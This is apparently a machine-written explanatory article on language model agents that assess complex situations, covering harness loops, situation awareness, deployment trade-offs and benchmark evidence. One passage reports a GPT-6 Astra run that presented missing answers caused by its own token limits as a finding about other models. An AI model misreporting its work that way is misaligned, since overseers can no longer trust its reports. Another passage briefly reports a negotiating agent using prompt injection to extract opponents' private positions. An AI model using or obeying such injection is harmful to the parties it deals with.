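# Language Model Agents for Tasks That Require Assessing Complex Situations

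## What a language model agent does when it assesses a situation

A language model agent is a computer program that lets a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, choose a series of actions. The program shows the model some information, carries out the action the model selects, shows it the result, and repeats this until the job ends. Companies use these agents to write software, do research and deal with customers. In much of this work, the instructions do not specify what to do. Before an agent can sensibly decide how to handle a complaint or negotiate a contract, it has to find out who wants what, which facts are missing and what could go wrong. This is situation assessment, which means noticing the relevant facts, working out what they mean together, and foreseeing what may follow.

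### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns text into more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or correct answers to mathematical and programming problems that a computer can check. When someone uses the finished model, software converts their text into tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, though these steps may not fully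 explain the answer.

On its own, a model can do very little about a refund. It "answers one prompt and stops", according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models and software. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot look anything up. The harness makes up for these limits. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* defines it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps track of its place in the task.

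A tool is any operation that the harness can perform at the model's request, such as searching a database, running a program, sending an email or paying out money. The model writes the request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and the details the tool needs, and the harness carries it out. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop, and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The wider sense, in which the harness is everything in the agent except the model, is more useful for evaluating an agent, because a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together.

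*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will see, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message and no tool request. The message may be an answer or a question.

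Suppose an online marketplace uses such an agent to handle disputed refunds. A customer writes that a $240 coffee machine arrived with a cracked housing and asks for a refund. An independent seller supplied the machine, and a courier delivered it. Under the marketplace's policy, customers can recover the price of damaged goods if they complete their claim, including a photograph, within 30 days of delivery.

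On the first turn, the prompt contains the agent's instructions, the policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and requests the order record. The harness fetches the record, which shows that the parcel arrived 26 days ago and includes a note in which the seller insists that the machine was intact when it left the warehouse.

On the second turn, the model has all of this in its context and requests the courier's delivery record. A neighbour signed for the parcel, and the driver noted no damage.

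On the third turn the model writes to the customer, asking for photographs of the machine and the box and warning her that she has four days left. It could have requested a refund or written a refusal instead. The loop stops because the model's message contains no tool request. Her reply will restart it with a prompt that includes everything so far.

(Makers of agents count turns differently. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, counts every pass through the loop in its developer documentation, as above. Bolin counts everything between the user's message and the agent's reply as a single turn. A claim that an agent needed "three turns" means little until one knows which.)

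The harness affects what the agent can assess. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can handle in one call, and a long dispute with many attachments may fill it. Harnesses commonly respond by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may then disappear, and details such as the neighbour's signature may be lost in the same way. The harness can also block an action, such as a payment above some limit. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot go on.

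### Endsley's three levels

The idea that people must assess a situation before they can act well in it has a long history in aviation. The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Situational Awareness*, a summary from the engineering association IEEE, credits the definition to Endsley's 1995 paper in the journal *Human Factors*. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will probably do next.

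In the refund case, perception means picking out the facts that matter, such as the delivery date and the neighbour's signature, from a prompt that also contains many irrelevant details, such as the machine's colour.

Comprehension means putting those facts together with a goal in mind. The courier's clean record is very weak evidence against the customer because a neighbour signed for the parcel. The neighbour had no reason to open it, and so would not have complained at the door about a crack inside the box. An agent could retrieve both facts and repeat them accurately without making this connection. Endsley made the same point about people, noting that a novice may perceive everything an expert does and still be far worse at integrating it.

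Projection is predicting how the situation will develop. If the agent tells the customer to send the machine back for inspection first, the 30 days will run out while the machine is in the post. If the agent pays at once and she throws the box away, the marketplace may have nothing to show the courier when it tries to recover the money.

Endsley's account distinguishes misunderstanding a situation from making a bad decision about it, which is probably its most useful feature for anyone examining an agent. Endsley cited the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an approaching airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down. The error was in identifying the aircraft, not in the rule for dealing with hostile aircraft. Similarly, an agent that refuses the refund because "the courier found no damage" has applied a defensible rule to a situation it has misread, and a stricter refund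 policy will not fix that.

Which elements of a situation matter depends on the task, and Endsley held that no single list would be valid for both pilots and factory operators. To judge whether an agent assesses refunds well, one first has to work out what there is to notice in a refund. Endsley's theory explains awareness through human attention and memory, but the three levels describe what an assessment should contain, and a language model need not reach them in the same way.

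### What makes a situation complex

Many refunds barely need assessing. For example, a customer returns an unworn shirt within the week, the policy allows it, and the agent pays the refund. The coffee machine case is harder for several reasons.

Some of the information is hidden from the agent. It cannot see the box, does not know how the seller packed it, and cannot tell whether the customer dropped the machine herself. It can only take actions that may reveal such facts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, is built around this condition. The agent has tools, a written policy and a customer to talk to, played by a second language model with a private script. The agent cannot see the script or the shop's database, so it has to question the customer and query the database.

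Researchers describe such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. The world has a true state, each action may change that state, and the decision-maker receives only observations that depend on it. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the hidden state of τ-bench into the contents of the database and the situation of the customer, who may disclose what she wants a little at a time. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, write the agent's behaviour at each step as a product:

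π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history so far (what the agent has observed, reasoned and done), z is the next piece of reasoning and a is the next action. The formula gives the probability that the agent reasons z and then does a. The right-hand side does not include the true state of the world. The agent has to infer the state of the cracked machine from the history alone, so an omission from the history can lead it to a wrong conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

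The parties want different things. The customer wants $240, the seller wants to keep it, and the courier would prefer that no one file a claim. The marketplace, for which the agent works, doesn't want to lose the customer or the seller. Each party also chooses what to tell the agent. The seller's note is evidence about the machine, but it is also part of the seller's case for keeping the money, and an agent that overlooks this misunderstands the note.

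The considerations on each side have no common unit. Paying costs a known sum, refusing loses some goodwill, paying too readily is unfair to an honest seller, and passing the case to a member of staff takes time. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes a sample test for a refund to a frustrated customer, and its criteria are just as mixed. The agent should show empathy, explain the outcome clearly, verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and finish within ten turns. The designer can require the agent to meet every criterion, or weight them and set a pass mark. Either way, the designer is judging how much an apology is worth, and more information about the coffee machine would not settle that.

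Finally, consequences unfold over time, and some actions rule out others. In one τ-bench task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. An agent that processes the exchange as soon as she mentions it does something she asked for, but prevents the return that would have saved her more. In the coffee machine case, the consequences extend further into the future, since a refused customer may dispute the payment through her bank weeks after the agent has finished.

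### Tests, scores and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems. The score is usually the share of tasks that a system gets right. τ-bench, for example, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and each attempt scores one or zero. To score one, the agent must leave the database in exactly the state that the correct outcome requires and give the customer the information she needs. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both sums. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass under this rule even if it broke the policy along the way, for instance by processing the return without asking her to confirm. In their 2024 trials, GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, but these figures are now out of date.

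A score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple method or a person on the same tasks. If the customer deserves the money in 70 of 100 disputed refunds, a program that approves every refund scores 70%. An agent that reads every message and record and scores 75% is only five points better than that program. If experienced staff score 95% on the same cases, the agent is also 20 points below them.

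The older kind of benchmark consists of questions with fixed answers. One example is MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, on which leading models score over 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each question gives the candidate all the information they need, and the answer to one question doesn't affect the next. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) contrasts traditional benchmarks, which provide all the information at the start, with τ-bench, where the agent has to gather it through conversation.

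In an interactive task, the agent's actions determine what it sees next. If it never requests the courier's record, the neighbour's signature never enters the prompt. The agent then reasons about a simpler dispute than the real one, and its first mistake can lead to others. An exam question about the same refund that supplied the signature would test comprehension and perhaps projection, but not whether the agent would have looked for it.

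Other parties' behaviour also matters. The model that plays the customer words its replies differently from run to run, so the same agent may face a slightly different conversation each time. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the customer, whereas *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* used a small Llama model, so their scores may not be directly comparable. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the successor to τ-bench adds 114 tasks about telephone service in which the customer can use tools too, so the customer's actions can change the situation.

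In *LLM-Deliberation*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) observed that interest was growing in using language models as agents for real tasks "that may require assessing complex situations", while understanding of how the models reason and decide remained limited. They attributed this limited understanding partly to a lack of dedicated benchmarks, and proposed negotiation games with secret scores as one remedy. There are now many more benchmarks and far more capable agents, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

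## Deciding whether a task should go to an agent

Before testing an agent on a task, someone has to decide whether it makes sense to hand the task over. That depends on what they hope to gain, how much harm a mistake would do and how well people do the work now. A high benchmark score doesn't measure any of these. For example, an agent might be excellent at handling refunds and still be a poor choice for a shop that gets six refund requests a week.

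### Why people want agents

The most obvious reasons to use an agent are cost and speed. An agent can read a complaint, look up the order and draft a reply within minutes at any hour, usually for much less than an employee's wages. It is less clear how much time this saves in practice, partly because surveys tend to ask about AI in general. In a survey of 38,375 American adults, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026, *AI and Time at Work*) found that a third of workers said AI saves them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These figures are workers' own estimates and don't measure the quality of the work.

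An agent may not need to be very good to be worth using on work that no one has time to do. A large company may buy from thousands of small suppliers but have only enough negotiators for the biggest hundred, so the other contracts renew automatically on last year's terms. An agent negotiating those contracts would replace an automatic renewal, not a skilled negotiator. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use agents to reach binding deals with more suppliers than a human team could handle. PYMNTS is a trade publication, and its account doesn't establish that the deals are good.

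Other people want representation. Many tenants and job applicants bargain badly or not at all, and few can pay someone to do it for them. Michelle Vaccaro, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School, told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give such people a skill they have never been able to afford. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the story, she added that the gap would widen if the best agents went mainly to those with the most resources. A representative also has to know what the client wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a trial in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, the agents traded well but had too little information about the employees.

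An organisation's reasons for wanting AI may not predict the results. In a July 2026 working paper, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave did not consistently correspond with later outcomes in their industries, according to the news site TechInformed.

Several of the uses that Abdelnabi and colleagues gave in 2023 as reasons to study negotiation now exist. They listed scheduling meetings, satisfying customers, agreeing on contracts, authorising loans and mediating peace. They could already cite products for the more everyday uses: Google's Duplex, which telephones businesses to make bookings; customer service bots; contract assistants from Icertis and Luminance; and Pactum's autonomous negotiator. Customer service agents have since become so common that the US Census Bureau uses them as an example when it asks businesses about AI. Personal agents that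 negotiate salaries are still at the stage of trials and preparation. Abdelnabi and colleagues named no product for loans or peace mediation. Lenders have long used scoring formulas, but applying a formula to a standard form is not assessing a situation in the sense meant here.

### How much people use them

The main surveys measure any use of AI, so they give only a rough upper limit on the use of agents. The newest business figure comes from the Census Bureau through a Goldman Sachs note, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running set of survey results, covers employees. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

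| Source | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, from Census data | US businesses | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers | For work, at least monthly | 45% |
| Gallup | US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees | At work, daily | 16% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |

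Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a car manufacturer as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, put AI use at 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data that an average of about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026.

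The answers also depend on the question's wording. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which gave much lower figures. Its examples of AI have included machine learning and voice recognition, which need not involve a language model. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", formerly AI, and no one yet knows how the change will affect responses.

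Very little of this use seems to involve handing over a decision. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks that people still perform, and that the most common uses in workers' tasks were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Those answers are nearly a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. But Gallup found in May that only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, although 65% reported a positive effect on their productivity. Even Anthropic, which has more reason than most to be optimistic, described business use of AI as in its infancy when it filed to go public, according to The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents*.

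Anthropic is also preparing for agents that negotiate on behalf of individuals. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was consulting law firms about how an agent should represent a client when negotiating a price, settling a customer service dispute or seeking a better salary offer. According to Colliander, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. One idea is for the user to sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. The company is also considering how often the agent should check with its client, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The report relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, and Anthropic declined to comment.

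### Reasons to keep a task away from an agent

People often cannot tell whether an agent did well. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who consult AI have unrealistic expectations, bring inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and second-guess their counsel more often. Lawyers have an interest in saying so, but the problem is general. The people who would gain most from an agent's help are often the least able to check its work, because a client who could recognise an irrelevant precedent would need less help. An organisation can pay an expert to check instead, but this reduces the saving, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever the agent proposes.

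Some mistakes can be corrected later, such as refusing a refund, but disclosing a confidential price can't be undone. Vaccaro and researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. PYMNTS reports that one successful entrant tricked opposing agents into revealing their private positions. It used prompt injection, which means writing a message so that the model reading it treats part of the text as an instruction. Human negotiators can also let secrets slip, but not because they mistake text in the other side's email for an instruction they must follow.

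The number of cases an agent handles makes this worse. An agent that misreads the refund policy may repeat the mistake in thousands of cases before anyone checks. If one employee misreads it, the error affects that employee's cases, and a colleague who reads the policy differently may notice.

Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is hard to assign. When an employee wrongly refuses a refund, a manager can ask why and retrain them. When an agent does, the fault could lie in the marketplace's policy, the harness or the model, and a different company may be responsible for each. Each company can plausibly blame the others, and the customer doesn't know whom to pursue.

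Human representatives work under rules that partly solve this problem. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest agents may need an equivalent certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients. Anthropic acknowledged in April that the legal and policy frameworks for AI that makes deals on people's behalf do not yet exist. A signed mandate would record what the client authorised, but it would not determine who pays when an agent stays within its instructions and makes a terrible deal. It also helps only if the agent obeys it. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026) asks whether "rogue" behaviour by general-purpose models holds lessons for agents in legal practice.

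Finally, simpler software or a person may do the job better than an agent. If a rule depends only on a date and a price already in the database, a few lines of ordinary code will apply it identically every time, and a programmer can test every branch. Some tasks need a person because the important facts aren't recorded on any computer. A manager who visits a struggling supplier's factory can see idle machines that no one would mention in an email. And a bereaved customer may want to talk to a person even if the agent would reach the same decision.

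### Five questions to ask

These considerations suggest five questions to answer in writing before choosing an agent:

1. What is hidden from the agent, and how could it find out?
2. Whom can the decision help or hurt, including people who never deal with the agent?
3. How will anyone know whether it went well, and how soon?
4. What can someone undo afterwards, and by when?
5. What does the present method achieve?

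An organisation that has never measured its own staff's error rate could estimate it by taking 200 old cases at random and having two experienced employees decide each one again, without seeing the original decision or each other's. The share of cases in which both contradict the original decision is a rough estimate of the current error rate. If the two employees disagree with each other in 10% of cases, an agent that disagrees with either of them about that often may be doing as well as a colleague would.

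### Refunds under a written policy

Suppose the marketplace in the coffee machine dispute receives 1,000 refund requests a week. In 800 of them, as with the unworn shirt, the database already holds every fact the policy mentions. A fixed program should handle those.

The remaining 200 are disputes. As with the coffee machine, the hidden facts are mostly about how the damage happened. The decision affects the customer, the courier and the seller, who may lose $240 without ever communicating with the agent.

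Success is easy to misjudge. Some customers who are wrongly refused will shop elsewhere instead of complaining, and the marketplace's records will show a closed case. Counting complaints would therefore make an agent that refuses too often look better than it is. Experienced staff need to re-decide a random sample of closed cases, including those that drew no complaint. The marketplace can reverse a wrong refusal once it finds out, but recovering a payment from a customer is much harder.

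Whether the agent is worth using then depends on a comparison with the staff. Say that an employee costs $6 per dispute and the agent costs $0.50, that the agent makes three more mistakes per 100 cases, and that a mistake costs $80 on average. The extra mistakes cost $2.40 per case, which leaves a gain of $3.10:

6.00 − 0.50 − (0.03 × 80) = 3.10

If the marketplace pays someone $4 to review each decision, the gain falls to $1.50 even if the reviewer catches every extra mistake. Reviewing every decision saves money only when the average mistake costs more than about $133 ($4 divided by 0.03). With these invented figures, the marketplace should use the agent for ordinary disputes, check a sample of its decisions, and send disputes over expensive items to a person. The real rate of extra mistakes could easily change that answer, and nobody will know that rate without a test.

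### A supplier contract

A food company might have 400 small packaging suppliers whose contracts renew automatically each year. Automatic renewal gets no discount, so almost any discount an agent gets looks like a success. A fairer baseline is a form letter asking every supplier for 3% off. If the letter would get an average discount of 1% and the agent gets 1.5%, the agent has added half a percentage point.

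The supplier's costs, other customers and lowest acceptable price are all hidden from the agent, and some of the company's own interests may well be too. The production manager may know that one supplier always finds a van in an emergency. If no one has written this down, the agent will bargain as though that supplier were interchangeable with the rest. Those hurt by a bad deal would include the staff of both the factory and the supplier, who took no part in the negotiation.

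The company knows the price on the day it signs, but it takes months to find out whether the boxes are good and the deliveries punctual. An evaluation that ends at the signature will favour an agent that wins discounts by accepting vague delivery terms. The company can usually withdraw before signing, but afterwards it is bound for the contract's term, and this year's concession becomes the starting point for next year's talks.

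Disclosing a maximum price is also irreversible. The harness can reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping the maximum out of the model's prompt and checking each offer against it before sending. A patient counterpart might still work out the limit from where the offers stop rising.

Small renewals therefore look like a reasonable place to try an agent, because each one matters little and 400 of them give the company enough results to learn from. The contract with the only maker of an essential ingredient is a bad place to try one, since that negotiation happens just once a year and a failure could close the factory.

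### Sorting patients' messages by urgency

In the third case, a clinic receives 1,000 messages a week through its website, and a nurse reads them in order of arrival. Most are about prescriptions and appointments. About ten need attention the same day, and the senders may not realise it. "Very tired, and my jaw has ached since this morning" could describe a bad night or a heart attack. The agent might check the patient's record or ask a question, but it can't see the patient's colour or hear their breathing.

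The decision affects every patient in the queue, because moving one message up moves others down. Some mistakes are also much more harmful than others. Ranking a prescription request too high wastes a few minutes of the nurse's time, while ranking a heart attack too low may cause irreversible damage.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. If 10 of 1,000 messages are urgent, a program that marks none as urgent is 99% accurate. An agent that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 50 others is only 94.9% accurate, but it is more useful. The clinic therefore has to count missed urgent messages and false alarms separately.

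The clinic also has to find the urgent messages that the agent wrongly ranks low. If the agent answers or files low-ranked messages without a nurse seeing them, the clinic may not find out about a mistake until a patient is in hospital, or at all. It is safer to let the agent change only the reading order, with a nurse still reading every message by the same deadline as before. An urgent message that the agent missed then waits no longer than the clinic already allows, and the nurse discovers the error on reading it.

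Even so, the evidence would build up slowly. The agent would receive about 100 urgent messages in ten weeks. If it caught 90 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%, a range too wide to justify letting messages go unread.

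## Deciding whether existing test scores are enough

Building a test of how well an agent handles refunds, contracts or patients' messages takes time. Developers already publish benchmark scores with every new model, and if those scores were a good enough guide, most organisations would not need to build their own test.

### The argument for dedicated benchmarks

The general argument for building tests like the negotiation games of Abdelnabi and colleagues goes roughly like this:

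1. Tests with fixed answers leave out much of what makes a situation complex: gathering information through interaction, coping with hidden facts, and dealing with other parties.
2. Agents sometimes fail at these things, and the failures matter in use.
3. A good score is no reason to trust an agent with something the test left out, unless other evidence shows that the two go together.
4. So good scores on fixed-answer tests cannot, by themselves, justify giving an agent such a task.

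The argument depends on the third step, which is easy to overlook. Employers hire accountants partly on exam results because they believe that people who do well in the exam tend to do well in the job, even though the exam doesn't include clients who lie. If agents that do well in tests also tended to do well in the job, published scores might be enough.

The first step also needs some care, because a fixed answer doesn't rule out interaction. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAgentBench*, built 374 tasks in 104 scenarios from questions that people had posted online. An agent may have to browse websites, operate a phone or watch a video to answer them. Yet each task has one correct answer, and a program checks it by matching text. To make this possible, annotators rewrote open-ended questions until each had a short, unambiguous answer that would not change over time. A parent's question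 about which school would suit a shy child might become a question about which school charges least. The agent still has to search, but it no longer has to weigh anything up. It is also hard to write such a question about a counterpart whose reply depends on what the agent says. (The best product, Manus, solved 35% of the tasks and people solved 69%, but the systems date from 2024 and 2025.)

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for the second step by testing 27 language models in eight environments, including a database, an online shop and a card game. In one environment, a host program had the full story behind a strange event and answered the agent's guesses with only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The agent's score was the share of the plot it worked out. Liu and colleagues named poor long-term reasoning, poor decision-making and failure to follow instructions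 as the main causes of failure. Some agents wrote requests in the wrong format or chose actions that didn't exist, and others ran out of turns. GPT-4 was the strongest model, but even it was not yet usable in practice.

These results are too old to show what a current model can do, but the list of causes is still useful. A harness can detect a badly formatted request and have the model try again, but it has no simple way to detect a poor decision.

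*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. It gave agents fixed questions on finance and business, followed by three interactive tasks: a consulting case, stock control with late deliveries, and planning staff and projects for a simulated firm. It compared different methods on the same model, varying, for example, how the agent used memory or revised its drafts. With GPT-4.1, a method called ACE scored highest on easy calculations, at 96%, but earned the least in the simulated firm, at 2.9 million. The best method earned 8.2 million, and simply having the model reason step by step earned 7.8 million.

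Yang and colleagues conclude that scores on fixed questions do not reliably predict performance on interactive decisions. Their comparison used GPT-4.1, an old model, and is more useful for choosing a harness than for choosing a model. The result should still worry anyone choosing an agent by its exam scores.

### Whether general ability predicts the rest

Someone who trusts published scores can reply that a sufficiently capable model will do well at nearly every task, including untested ones. After all, the models that got request formats wrong in 2023 have successors that complete work that would take a skilled person a day.

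The best-known evidence for this view is the "time horizon" of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share METR's chart, often to suggest that models may soon replace much of human knowledge work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. One way to write it is:

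p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

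An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. If β were 1, the same agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, which is as long as an employee might well spend on a disputed refund.

Most of METR's tasks also differ from a dispute in that a program can check the result. Developers can use such checks to reward a model in training, which is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to appear. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI has warned that the recent acceleration in AI progress on mathematics and programming may not extend to other work.

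METR did include some tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at tasks that need judgement too. A year ago their evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

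Epoch AI tests more directly whether general ability carries over. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one general index and also grades models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders use a rubric, a written list of criteria, and hold the models to the standard they would apply to an employee's work.

In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Their scores on the general index were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), so the index looked like a good guide at that point.

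In November, the index didn't match results on Epoch's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models, including the successors to those two. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. The 17-point gap is only a rough estimate, because it comes from a small set of tasks at one employer. Still, a buyer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either model.

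One of the October failures was a failure of situation assessment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In Endsley's terms, the agent perceived that answers were missing but misunderstood why.

Differences between industries create a similar problem. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 382 task instances in 100 professional scenarios, from emergency triage to customs processing. A language model simulated the software the agent would use in each job. GPT-5.2 came first overall with 79.6%, but other models beat it in four of the ten industries. In commerce, for example, it scored 67% and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 81%.

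Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The healthcare scores differ in steps of nearly five points, which implies about 21 tasks. Kimi K2.5's lead over GPT-5.2 (81% to 76%) is therefore probably a single task. By the same reasoning, the 14-point gap in commerce is about five tasks out of 36.

OccuBench's results on faulty data combine all the industries and are more convincing. The models averaged 67.5% when the simulated software worked normally, 62.6% when it sometimes returned error messages, and 53.4% when it left out part of the data without warning. An agent that does well with complete records may therefore do much worse in an office with patchy ones, and a general score would not show this.

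General scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because a model that trails on all of them is unlikely to be the best at handling refunds. They are much less useful for choosing between the top-scoring models or deciding whether the best model is good enough.

### Whether only deployment can tell

One could also conclude that no benchmark is worth much, and that the only way to learn how an agent performs is to put it to work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the lengths from the chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam matched models to the chart, but OpenAI also reports, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than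 on METR's original tasks. A purpose-built test could also overstate how well an agent does at real work, which always includes things the test's designer did not think of.

This is a good reason to keep measuring after an agent starts work, but it doesn't justify starting without a test. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, an organisation would have to let the agent handle about 3,000 cases, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. The marketplace, with 200 disputes a week, would take 15 weeks to reach that number, and the mistake would cost some money. The clinic, with ten cases a week, would take nearly six years, and if the mistake is to overlook an urgent message, a patient might die before anyone noticed the problem.

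A test can deliberately include situations that are rare at work. The clinic could give the agent 300 invented urgent messages in an afternoon, with no patients waiting for the answers. Hu and colleagues give a similar reason for simulating hospitals and power plants, where mistakes can be irreversible and outsiders can't access the real software. Researchers can also run trials with real people but nothing at stake, as they have done by asking members of the public to use language models for imaginary medical decisions.

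### What current benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks now test agents on tasks fairly close to the work organisations want them to do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, for which UC Berkeley researchers collected assignments such as legal filings and financial models from more than 250 professionals. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects. In *ShellBench* (2026), Koc, Washikar and colleagues wrote personal-assistant errands, such as choosing a restaurant, based on patterns in more than 10 million requests.

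The table also includes τ-bench and the consulting part of EnterpriseBench. In the consulting part, the agent must question an interviewer to learn the facts of a business case. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's work.

| Work | Benchmark and size | Grading | Top score and date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | τ-bench, 165 tasks | A program checks the final database and what the agent told the customer | 61% retail, 35% airline (GPT-4o, 2024; out of date) | Third parties such as sellers; breaches of policy along the way |
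| Office deliverables | Agents' Last Exam, 1,490 assignments | Pass or fail on the finished product, with no partial credit | 26.2% (Codex with GPT-5.5, July 2026) | How close a failed piece of work came; what happens after delivery |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index, 240 projects | People judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Discussion with the client during the work |
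| Business strategy | EnterpriseBench, 423 consulting cases | A model judge marks structure, calculation, business sense and communication | 8.28 points; the weakest method got 6.38 (DeepSeek-V3, September 2026) | Office politics; evidence in slides, spreadsheets and emails |
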